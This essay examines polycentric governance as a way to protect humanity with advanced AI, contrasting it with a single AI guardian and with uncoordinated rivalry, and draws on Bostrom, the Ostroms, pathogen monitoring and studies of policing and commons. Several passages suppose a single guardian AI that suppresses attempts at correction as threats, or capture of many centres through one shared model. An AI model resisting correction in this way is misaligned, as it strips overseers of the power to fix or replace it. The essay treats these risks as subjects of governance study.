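# Polycentric governance and the protection of humanity with advanced AI

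## One guardian, open rivalry, or shared protection

Polycentric governance is rule by several decision centres that are formally independent, overlap in what they cover, take account of one another and share some rules. Scholars have mostly used the idea to study commons and public services. Applied to advanced AI, it would mean that many AI systems and human institutions, none of them supreme, together protect humanity from engineered pandemics, nuclear war, dangerous AI and other catastrophes. One alternative is a single guardian, an AI system or AI-backed authority with final power over protection worldwide. The other, the default if nobody arranges anything, is uncoordinated rivalry, in which states, companies and their AI systems each rely on their own strength and no effective common rules bind them.

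At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in teams, on software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) write in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI models outperform experts on tests of troubleshooting biology laboratory work. Such systems can already do part of the work of protecting humanity, and they can also add to the dangers it faces.

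### What counts as an existential risk

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently ruin what that life could have become. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves argues that extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is premature, since extinction will come eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe. The requirement that ruin be permanent excludes enormous disasters from which people recover. An earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as horrors that humanity could endure.

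The definition also covers fates other than extinction. Humanity might survive but stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in a dismal, irreparable form, or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them. One of Bostrom's examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A bad protector could therefore be an existential catastrophe itself, so any assessment of a protection scheme has to include that danger as well as the dangers the scheme removes.

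### What a protective AI system does

A protective AI system is one that people use to detect, prevent, block or repair large-scale harm. Detecting new pathogens is the use that has produced the most results so far. Most diagnostic tests look for a pathogen already identified. Cooke points out in *Preparing for the unknown* that scientists have not yet described most of the many millions of virus species, so a warning system that can detect only familiar threats will have gaps. The alternative is to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, and search it for anything that should not be there.

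In *METAGENE-1*, Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model for this purpose on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs of DNA and RNA from American wastewater, in fragments mostly 100 to 300 base pairs long. Standard software could not classify 41 per cent of those fragments, which suggests how much of the genetic material in sewage is unknown. A model that has learned what sewage normally contains can flag a fragment that looks unusual. METAGENE-1 achieved the best results to date on benchmarks for detecting human pathogens and did well in a first anomaly-detection exercise. Its developers call it an initial step, and benchmark tests differ considerably from a real outbreak.

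Pathogen monitoring networks already operate. *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes CASPER, a coalition of SecureBio, university laboratories and a US national laboratory. By October 2025, CASPER was processing samples from twenty American cities. Its software raises an alert when it detects a known pathogen of concern, and separately flags fragments with signs of genetic engineering. The engineering check has caught one engineered virus sequence, which was harmless and came from vaccine development at a site the network covered. By spring 2026, SecureBio counted 1.3 trillion sequencing reads in the network's public data. The UK Health Security Agency's *Sewage detectives* (2026) presents a separate system in England, PRISM, which tests one wastewater sample for many pathogens.

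In computer security, a protective system would read a program's code, find a flaw an attacker could exploit, write a fix and check that the program still runs. To verify an arms agreement, it might compare satellite images and sensor readings with each party's declarations and report any mismatch to human inspectors.

These jobs require very different amounts of power. A sewage monitor needs samples and someone to alert. A system that had to stop a person from releasing the pathogen would need to watch people closely and be able to use force. The dispute over a single guardian is mostly about who should hold that kind of power.

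### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Much of this dispute takes place within the framework of Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

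Three features define that condition:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly condemn.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are involved.
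- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines it as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The population figure is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He chose the lower threshold because a disaster well short of extinction could be bad enough to justify leaving the default condition despite reasonable objections.

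He then sorts possible vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why. In a Type-1 vulnerability, "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes easy, as it would if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred, which in a world of eight billion means over 8,000 people. A weapon that is harder to make can also qualify if it is destructive enough, such as a pathogen that took five semi-skilled people a year to make but could kill billions in a single release. The present worry about engineered pandemics falls under this type. Scharfman and Strahle hold that AI and falling costs are lowering the barrier for poorly resourced attackers, while defences depend on physical infrastructure that grows much more slowly.

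In a Type-2a vulnerability, "safe first strike", a few powerful actors have both the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. During the Cold War, missile submarines that an enemy could not find preserved the ability to retaliate, which reduced the incentive to strike first. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to fire before the other did. Bostrom sees a similar danger in a race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a less cautious rival.

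In Type-2b, "worse global warming", a great many actors have reason to do things that each cause a little harm, though none could do much harm alone. The example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, where the combined effect of ordinary driving and heating would be catastrophic.

In Type-0, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that everyone has judged safe accidentally converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. The estimated chance of this is negligible, but the analysis behind that estimate could be wrong. Scientists calculated that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the yield.

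Bostrom finds the gentler remedies only partly effective. He estimates, for instance, that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to destroy civilisation, would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because nobody knows how many such people a new technology would require before it devastated civilisation, and the number could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the residual reduces it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 to 10 per cent of the plausible range if that range spans three to six powers.

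Bostrom argues that a general solution has to close two gaps. Preventive policing must become good enough in every state to stop any individual or small group from carrying out a gravely illegal act. Global governance must become strong enough to solve the most serious problems between states, even when they have powerful incentives to defect. Some dangers require both. If anybody can make a pathogen that kills billions, a single state that declines to police its own citizens exposes everyone else. Bostrom illustrates what such policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review whatever looks suspicious. The scheme would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

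Even a world authority would do little to prevent an honest mistake. In a Type-0 case, by definition, well-coordinated actors would decide to go ahead, so an authority that trusted a faulty calculation would also approve the fatal experiment.

Bostrom leaves the truth of the hypothesis open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He allows for a continuum of views between the two. Nielsen also argues that the existence of "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, immensely destructive and nearly ungovernable procedures, depends on circumstances as well as on physics. For example, whether a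 molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets. If so, defenders can make the world less vulnerable by changing those circumstances, as well as by watching people more closely.

### The appeal of a single guardian, and the fear of one

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had already named the singleton as the most direct way out of the default condition. A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. The most attractive form of single guardian is such a machine, which might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing security and a few other background conditions and leaving the rest alone.

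The appeal of a single guardian is that it would have no equals to race against. Dangerous arms races would end, and no state or clique could use a technological lead to dominate the rest. A single guardian could also respond faster. Negotiations between states can take decades, whereas Bostrom imagines a blogger posting a method of mass destruction that leaves only hours or days to respond. A looser version of this hope appears in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, identified six chains of argument from five speakers that superintelligent AI would solve humanity's existential threats, and so was more likely to save humanity from itself than to destroy it. That argument does not show that the protector should be a single system, which would require the further claim that several protectors could not coordinate.

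A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, need not be a guardian. His definition includes a world with no ruler in which everyone follows a single self-enforcing moral code, provided the code coordinates behaviour effectively. So even if some problems need a singleton in his sense, they may not need a supreme protector, because rules that bind many centres might be enough.

The fear of a single guardian is that, if it went wrong, no other society could replace it or prompt it to reform. In a world of many states, competitors can overtake a failing state, some of its people can leave, better techniques can arrive from abroad, and the success of other societies can inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom lists these processes and concedes that none of them would operate in a bad singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." Surveillance and other security technologies might also make such an order permanently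 stable. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom again warns that world government could be a "single point of failure".

A single guardian could fail because its values are wrong. A system with a mistaken idea of harm would enforce that idea everywhere, and it could suppress attempts at correction as threats. The guardian could also be captured, even if engineers get its values right. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if an AI is powerful enough to dominate humanity and faithfully pursues human goals, the people who hold a monopoly on it can choose to take control of humanity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that an American monopoly, which some favour as a safeguard against totalitarian rule by others, could empower dictators at home. The plan also assumes that China would not start a preventive war to stop it.

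A single guardian can break down even if it never abuses its power. If its sensors fail or an attacker disables its software, nobody else will be ready to take over, because the guardian will have kept everyone else from holding comparable power.

Safeguards inside the guardian could reduce these dangers. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself, and his later paper proposes surveillance systems that run only when several independent stakeholders give permission. But the variety would last only as long as the guardian tolerated it. The permission rule protects people only if the stakeholders have power that the guardian cannot take away, and a guardian limited in this way no longer has the final say.

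### The third arrangement

Polycentric governance would base all protection on limits of that kind. Its centres would be human, AI or mixed bodies that can make and carry out decisions in some domain without another body's permission. Examples include a health agency with its own pathogen monitors and an arms inspectorate with its own verification system. Their domains would overlap, so that one centre could notice another's failure and perhaps remedy it. All centres would accept a minimum set of common rules, including rules for settling disputes.

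Overlapping authority does not by itself close either of Bostrom's gaps. If a single lapse can kill billions, adding protectors with separate territories may only add places where a lapse can happen. Protectors built on similar AI models may all miss the same threat, and strong centres may turn on one another or merge into the single guardian they were supposed to replace. The question is whether many AI systems and human institutions, with overlapping and partly independent authority under common rules, could prevent the catastrophes that uncoordinated rivalry would allow. They would also have to leave enough power outside each centre to correct or replace it if it errs, falls into the wrong hands or breaks down.

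## What makes an arrangement polycentric

The idea of polycentric governance grew out of an argument about whether a society can keep order without a supreme authority. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, appears to have coined the term in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). In *Polycentricity* (1972), the political scientist Vincent Ostrom sets out Polanyi's distinction between two kinds of order. In a directed order, one authority controls everybody through a single chain of command, and in the extreme case can order one subordinate to destroy another. In a polycentric order, many actors act independently but adjust to one another within a general system of rules.

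Polanyi's examples were markets and courts. Traders pursue their own advantage under the laws of property and contract, and no superior tells them what to buy. Judges decide cases independently but must give reasons that other judges and lawyers can criticise. Polanyi did not extend the idea to government. As Ostrom reads him, he assumed that every society needs some oligarchy with ultimate authority to uphold the framework in which markets and courts operate. If he was right, a polycentric system of protection would still need a single authority above it.

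A decade earlier, the political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren and the economist Charles Tiebout had applied the term to American metropolitan areas, where cities, counties, special districts and state and federal agencies all governed the same population (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren 1961). Reformers saw "organized chaos" and wanted one government for each region, a model the three nicknamed "Gargantua". The three replied that the apparent chaos might be a working system. They called a pattern of government polycentric if it had many centres of decision making that were formally independent of one another. Only observation could show whether the centres in a given region competed, cooperated and settled disputes predictably enough to count as a system. They declined to judge in advance whether such a system would outperform a single government.

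In his 1972 paper, Ostrom admitted that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected the role of rules in the earlier one. A region with many governments, unlike a region with one, needs somebody to make and enforce rules that bind the governments themselves. Polanyi would have left that job to an oligarchy. Ostrom turned instead to the constitutional theory of Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, in which several branches and levels of government hold powers of their own and can block one another. Officials enforce the constitution against other officials, with no single enforcer above them all.

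Elinor Ostrom, a political economist and Vincent's wife, extended the idea from cities to the global climate. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Elinor Ostrom, 2009), published in the year she won the Nobel prize in economics, challenged the standard theory of collective action. That theory predicts that nobody will cut emissions until an outside authority makes them, because everyone benefits from a stable climate whether or not they help protect it. She replied that many groups sharing a natural resource had organised themselves without such an authority. She agreed that no one country could solve the problem alone, but thought it dangerous to wait for a worldwide settlement. More than 180 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but the United States had not, and major signatories still disagreed about how far to cut emissions. Even a good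 treaty might fail without national and local efforts to support it. She proposed action at many levels at once, with monitoring at every level and networks through which each unit could learn from the others. Her Nobel lecture, published in 2010 as *Beyond Markets and States*, traced the research behind this view from water agencies and police departments to irrigation systems and forests.

Climate change suits her argument better than some other global dangers because emission cuts add up. A city that acts while its neighbours do nothing still reduces total emissions slightly. Partial effort achieves much less when a single lapse can cause the harm.

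### The five conditions

Aligica and Tarko, in an article also called *Polycentricity*, add that each centre's powers are limited as well as autonomous. Together with the Ostroms' work, this gives five conditions that one can check separately.

- There are several centres, each able to make and carry out decisions in some domain. A body that can only give advice does not count.
- The centres are formally independent, so that none needs another's permission to act within its domain. They can differ greatly in strength. Vincent Ostrom thought some inequality in the power to decide was unavoidable in any political system, but he ruled out any body with an ultimate monopoly on the legitimate use of force.
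- Their domains overlap, so that more than one centre can act on the same problem or for the same people.
- They take account of one another, whether by competing, making contracts, cooperating or bringing their disputes to a third party.
- They share common rules, which limit what each may do and include some way of settling disputes.

A constitution or an organisation chart can show how many centres there are, whether they are formally independent and where their domains overlap, but not whether they adjust to one another or obey the rules. Formally independent centres may also not be independent in practice. Vincent Ostrom's example is the American party boss of the late nineteenth century, who put loyal followers into office and then told them what to decide. A boss who controlled every office in this way would have turned a polycentric system into a "monocentric" one, with a single centre,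 without changing its formal structure.

Polanyi also used "spontaneous" as a synonym for "polycentric". Ostrom took this to mean that people must have incentives to set up new centres where they need them, to help enforce the rules, and to revise rules that have stopped working. He thought such a system could still be deliberately designed, since people who understand a rule's effects can choose rules that create those incentives. Spontaneity is therefore better treated as a condition for a polycentric system to last than as part of the definition.

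### How it differs from similar arrangements

People most often confuse polycentric governance with decentralisation. A ministry that lets its regional offices make decisions has decentralised, but it can take that authority back. In a polycentric system, no centre can revoke another's authority on its own.

Only some federations pass this test. Vincent Ostrom (1991), in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, which reprints the 1961 article, rejects the theory that every society must have a single centre of supreme authority. He uses "federalism" for systems of several autonomous governments, each able to enforce its own laws on individuals. A federation of that kind is polycentric, but one whose top level can overrule the others on any subject is not. A country's name is weak evidence of how it is governed. The name "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" suggested a federation of self-governing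 republics ("soviet" means council), but Ostrom writes that in practice the Communist Party leadership ran it as an autocracy.

Anarchy, meaning a world without common rules, fails the last condition, though an outsider can easily mistake a polycentric arrangement for anarchy. Ostrom quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's remark from the 1830s that American society looked disorderly on the surface, and that observers saw their mistake only when they looked deeper. Multipolarity, a narrower idea from international relations, means that several great powers have comparable strength. Those powers may follow common rules or none, so a multipolar world can be either polycentric or a case of uncoordinated rivalry.

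Critics dismissed the 1961 article as a "market model", a label that Ostrom's 1972 paper firmly rejected. A market is one kind of polycentric order, suited to goods that a seller can withhold from people who do not pay. Nobody can withhold the benefit of a prevented pandemic, so a market would supply too little prevention. Producers can still compete to supply it once a public body has agreed to pay. The 1961 article distinguishes providing a service, which means deciding to have it and pay for it, from producing it. From 1954 the new city of Lakewood, near Los Angeles, bought its municipal services from the county instead of producing them itself, and other cities followed. A health agency could similarly buy pathogen monitoring from competing laboratories and remain responsible for the result.

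A regime complex is a set of overlapping international agreements on one subject, with no ranking among them. *Polycentrism* (Gadinger and Scholte 2023), a survey of current research, lists the term among more than twenty that scholars use for present-day governing, and associates it with the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor. A regime complex is made up of agreements, while a polycentric system is made up of bodies that can decide and act. A regime complex may also lack any rule for when two agreements conflict. If it has one, and capable bodies carry out the agreements, it can form part of a polycentric system.

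### Four hard cases

The conditions are easier to grasp when applied to arrangements that look polycentric at first sight.

| Arrangement | Several centres | Formal independence | Overlapping domains | Mutual adjustment | Common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states that deter each other | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | Too few |
| The bodies that jointly run the internet | Yes | Yes, since 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on technical matters |
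| Ten copies of one AI model under one operator | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | Only the operator's orders |
| One dominant AI with advisory human councils | No | No | In name only | One-sided | None that bind the AI |

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none takes orders from another. They constantly adjust to one another, since each plans its forces around what its rivals could do. Their domains overlap through alliances and disputed territory, though each mostly governs its own land. Their common rules are weak. The United Nations Charter forbids aggression, but five of the nine can veto any Security Council measure to enforce it against them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. No procedure that all nine accept would settle a dispute that one of them considered vital. Deterrence has so far kept them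 from nuclear war with each other, but it works through fear of retaliation and leaves each state free to decide what it will retaliate against. The arrangement is multipolar, with a few common rules. Further agreements on inspection and crisis communication would bring it closer to polycentric governance, even if the number of powers stayed the same.

The internet comes much closer. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain name system, five regional registries distribute numerical addresses, the Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, and thousands of network operators decide whom to connect with. Operators follow the standards largely because a network that ignored them could not exchange traffic with the others, so little outside enforcement is needed. Until 2016 the United States government oversaw ICANN's management of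 the central directory of domain names, so by a strict standard ICANN was not fully independent before then. The common rules determine how data travels, but there is much less agreement about what people may send or how states may attack one another's networks.

Ten copies of one model run by one operator are a single centre with ten agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, call this "singular governance", because one organisation controls every agent and can act on the whole system without consulting anybody. The copies might check each other's work and divide up tasks, but the operator could alter or switch off any of them. If ten organisations each ran one copy under rules they had all agreed on, the arrangement would resemble what they call "federated governance" and could satisfy all five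 conditions. Even then, the copies might all make the same mistake, because the independent authority that the definition requires does not guarantee that they fail independently.

Reid and colleagues reserve the word "polycentric" for open environments, where AI agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. They write that governance there emerges polycentrically, if it exists at all. That qualification matters because, by Ostrom's 1972 definition, a group of independent agents without common rules is not yet a polycentric system.

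A dominant AI with advisory human councils more clearly fails to be polycentric, because the councils cannot carry out decisions and so are not centres. Even a veto would not make them centres if it rested only on the AI's promise to respect it. Vincent Ostrom, borrowing from Rousseau, compares a supreme authority that promises to obey its own constitution to a person who makes a contract with himself and is then expected to enforce it.

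### Why many centres might do better

In the 1972 paper, Vincent Ostrom named three requirements for an efficient polycentric system. Its units must match the scale of the problems they deal with, cooperate where joint action benefits them, and have somewhere to take their conflicts. Later writers have made broader claims, and *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* lists at least six advantages, including competition, cooperation and perceived legitimacy. The mechanisms most relevant to protection are more specific, and some of them work against each other.

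Overlapping centres of authority allow each problem to go to a body of roughly the right size. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren give the example of Pasadena, a city that suffered badly from smog but could not control it, because the polluted air covered a far larger area. California set up air pollution districts by county, and when even counties proved too small, the state took on a growing share of the work. An authority can also be too large. The voters of a city of three million, for example, may be the wrong body to plan a neighbourhood playground. Some decisions about a pandemic have to cover the whole world, and for those a polycentric system needs at least one agreement or body with worldwide reach.

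Parallel trial and error is a second mechanism. An essay published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics considers a coast with many inshore fisheries, each of which needs rules to prevent overfishing. Nobody knows in advance which rules will work. If every fishery designs its own, some will fail, but the entire coast is far less likely to fail. If there are ten fisheries and any set of rules has a one-in-ten chance of failing, a single set imposed on all of them has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the whole coast. With ten independent sets, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion.

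By the same arithmetic, the chance that at least one of ten independent sets of rules fails is about 65 per cent. That risk is worth taking for fisheries, because a ruined fishery damages only itself and people at neighbouring fisheries can learn from the mistake. But it would be far too high if each set of rules were meant to contain a pathogen that could kill billions. The essay's argument also depends on the fisheries being "relatively separable", whereas a pathogen can spread from one place to another.

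One centre can remedy another's failure only if both can act on the same danger, so backup requires overlap. Vincent Ostrom made a related point about American federalism, in which a person wronged by one government can seek a remedy from another. He also answered the criticism that overlap is wasteful duplication, arguing that the FBI does not necessarily duplicate the work of state and local police, because similar agencies can offer different services to different communities. But trial and error works best where centres are separate enough to contain their mistakes, so a designer has to decide for each task whether trial and error or backup matters more.

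One form of mutual monitoring is comparison. When neighbouring cities publish what they spend and achieve, residents can see which city performs badly and press it to improve. Another form, which Ostrom took from Madison, is constitutional. Officials with separate powers and ambitions have reason to expose and block one another's abuses. Both forms need accurate information about other centres, and the constitutional form also needs centres strong enough to act on what they find.

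The remaining argument concerns local knowledge. According to the 1961 article, Gargantua might take two or three years to approve a street improvement even when residents were paying for it themselves. Vincent Ostrom explained in 1972 that large hierarchies become clumsy because people at the top have limited time and attention, and subordinates distort their reports to please them. Central decisions therefore rest on poor information, which gets worse as reports pass through more levels. Elinor Ostrom added that the people whom climate change harms most may have little representation at higher levels of government.

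Advanced AI weakens this last argument more than the others. Vincent Ostrom conceded that the limits on central control would not apply to an "Omniscient Observer" with perfectly obedient subordinates. No AI system is omniscient, but one that could read every sensor directly and run thousands of copies of itself to process the results would avoid much of the overload he described. It would also have fewer human subordinates to flatter it. The case for many centres would then rest more on his constitutional argument, which does not depend on how much a single guardian knows.

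### How such systems decay

Theorists of polycentric governance do not claim that it always works. *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, a systematic review by Baldwin, Thiel, McGinnis and Kellner (2023), finds it associated with both good and bad outcomes and concludes that it is "not a panacea". The review also proposes a framework for studying long-term change. In an earlier paper, *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020), McGinnis, Baldwin and Thiel looked for causes of decline within the systems themselves. A system that meets all five conditions at the start can later stop meeting them without any attack from outside, and the Ostroms' writings suggest several ways this might happen.

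Costs that cross borders are the most familiar problem. A city that forces its factories to cut pollution bears the full cost, while its neighbours share the cleaner air. As Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren observed, each community then excuses its own inaction by pointing to everybody else's. Communities also value the same protection differently, so those that want it less may refuse to pay what others consider a fair share. The three conceded that such cases might need an authority able to impose sanctions.

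Efforts to resolve these conflicts can weaken the centres' independence. If local governments appeal to a higher level, power tends to move upward, and the higher authority may bring unrelated interests into the settlement. Officials who fear this have reason to settle quietly among themselves. The 1961 article describes how local administrators agreed on common professional standards, negotiated in secret and suppressed information about their differences. They kept their formal independence but had fewer choices. Such settlements also undermine the reasons for having several centres, because residents cannot compare services when officials conceal the differences, and uniform standards leave less room for experiment.

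Cooperation can also turn into collusion. Ostrom warned in 1972 that public agencies might combine to raid the treasury. His remedy was for injured citizens to complain to other officials, which fails if those officials are part of the scheme. Gadinger and Scholte mention further problems identified in research on global governance, such as gridlock, weak accountability and "forum shopping", in which an actor takes its case to whichever body is most likely to agree.

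The most complete form of decay is the capture of all the centres at once. Ostrom took comfort from the American record. Party bosses had dominated several cities and states, but in nearly two hundred years nobody had built a political machine that controlled every centre of decision in the country. Part of his explanation was that a boss had to win many separate contests, under different rules and at different times, and keep the winners loyal afterwards. Much of that difficulty would disappear if the centres relied on one company's AI model to gather their information and draft their decisions. Whoever controlled the model could influence all the centres at once without winning any elections.

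## What research on commons and public services found

Nobody can run an experiment on preventing human extinction, so the evidence on polycentric governance comes from smaller problems. Policing is the closest comparison, because police provide protection. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, national commissions in the United States called for fewer and larger police forces, and one proposal would have cut the number of agencies serving metropolitan areas by as much as 90 per cent. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues noticed that none of the major recommendations cited empirical evidence, and they spent much of the 1970s collecting such evidence.

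### Police departments large and small

Indianapolis offered a natural experiment because the city had merged with the surrounding county into a single government, Unigov, but some towns in the county kept their own services. In a 1973 study described in Reason's *Centralized Policing Is the Wrong Solution*, Ostrom and the political scientist Gordon Whitaker compared three of those towns with three city neighbourhoods of similar size and population. In addition to using the standard measures of police performance, they surveyed residents. Official records alone are a poor guide, because a department may record few crimes either because it prevented them or because it failed to write them down.

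The team made similar comparisons elsewhere, including the St. Louis area, where dozens of municipalities ran their own forces. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker compared five Black neighbourhoods in one metropolitan area, and cautioned against generalising from so few. The researchers matched neighbourhoods on factors such as housing density, income, age, race and home ownership. To judge efficiency, they compared residents' answers with estimates of police spending. Large departments were no more effective, responsive or efficient than small ones. Where residents of matched neighbourhoods reported different experiences, the small departments compared well.

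Matching cannot remove every difference, however. Towns that stayed out of a merger may have had more active citizens or better officials to begin with, and three towns are a small sample.

Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker (1976), in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery*, sampled 80 metropolitan areas in 31 states and identified 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes. The median patrol agency had only 12 full-time employees. Municipal departments with ten or fewer officers assigned almost all of them to patrol, while those with more than 150 assigned 56 per cent. At ten in the evening, a typical department of 5 to 20 officers had between a fifth and a quarter of them on the street, compared with about an eighth in a typical department of more than 150.

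Support services benefited from scale. Only 8 per cent of the agencies ran their own crime laboratory, 15 per cent trained their own recruits and 11 per cent held suspects before trial. Just 83 laboratories served all 80 areas, and state agencies ran nearly half of them. A laboratory needs expensive equipment and can serve many agencies, whereas patrol requires an officer in a particular place. A small department could send its evidence to a large laboratory without merging into a larger department.

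Ostrom and colleagues also looked at which agencies did what and when, and found very little of the duplication that critics of the existing system had assumed. Some small towns patrolled their own streets from eight in the morning until midnight, and the county sheriff took over for the night. State police kept to the motorways and major highways, which local officers rarely patrolled. Detectives from different agencies coordinated their investigations. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help outside their own territory, and half of the agencies that both gave and received it did not belong to any formal mutual aid agreement. Larger agencies were less likely to take part.

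Police could usually chase a suspect across jurisdictional boundaries. Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker reported in *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977) that 41 of the 50 states had passed laws that let officers from other states cross the border in pursuit of a suspect. Many had adopted the same model law, the Uniform Act on Fresh Pursuit. Independent governments had thus agreed on a common rule to keep criminals from escaping across their borders.

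The same report found that departments of 5 to 10 officers had fewer than 2,400 residents for each officer on patrol at 10 p.m., while departments with over 150 officers had more than 4,200. The most important limit on these findings is that nobody had yet shown what the extra patrols achieved, so the report warned against concluding that small departments protected people better. The survey also left out metropolitan areas with more than 1.5 million people, where the case for a large department might be different.

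A second phase of the research, in 1977, studied services in more detail in Rochester, St. Louis and St. Petersburg, and supplied data for Ostrom's *A Public Choice Approach to Metropolitan Institutions* (1983). Later experience has been less encouraging. Supporters of community policing, in which officers work closely with residents, drew on the Ostrom team's findings. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* concludes that the version American cities widely adopted was generally ineffective, and attributes much of this to how federal, state and local levels of government interacted. Higher levels can change what local police do without abolishing any local department. Indianapolis itself consolidated further in 2007, when the council merged the city police with the county sheriff's department to reduce spending, according to SAVI's *Trends in Crime* (2015), a study of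 the city's neighbourhoods.

The police studies suggest that many independent agencies can protect the same region without chaos, and can match a large agency on services that depend on being close to residents, provided they share facilities that need to operate at a large scale. The studies do not show that such a system can stop every instance of a crime, which no police force in the survey was required to do.

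### Eight principles for lasting commons

Ostrom's best-known work concerns commons, resources such as pastures and fisheries that many people use and anyone can deplete. The standard prediction was that users would ruin them unless a government took control or somebody divided them into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that were fragile or had failed. The successes included mountain pastures in Switzerland, village lands in Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check whether a farmer obeyed it.

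The successful commons shared general features, which she expressed as eight design principles, but they did not all share one set of rules. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested these principles in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, using 91 studies published after the book. They extracted 77 cases in which communities managed a forest, fishery, irrigation system or similar resource. For each case they recorded whether management had succeeded over the long term and which principles were present. They split three of the principles in two. The totals differ from row to row because they left a principle blank when a study did not describe it clearly.

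| Design principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules of use that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
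| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties that fit the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Small organisations nested within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

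Every principle was associated with success more often than with failure. The strongest result was for monitors who answered to the users. Two forests in Nepal illustrate why. In one, households paid and supervised two guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

Nesting, the principle closest to polycentric governance, had the weakest support and was the only one to miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Communities with several layers of organisation still did better than those without. But there is much stronger evidence that a community should oversee its own monitors than that it should belong to a larger structure.

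These figures show association, and the cause may run the other way. In a study of 95 community forests in India, forests with guards were in worse condition than those without, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in poor condition. Researchers who know that a commons succeeded may also find it easier to recognise good rules there. A rule may have no effect if it isn't enforced. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties for misusing the forest, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well.

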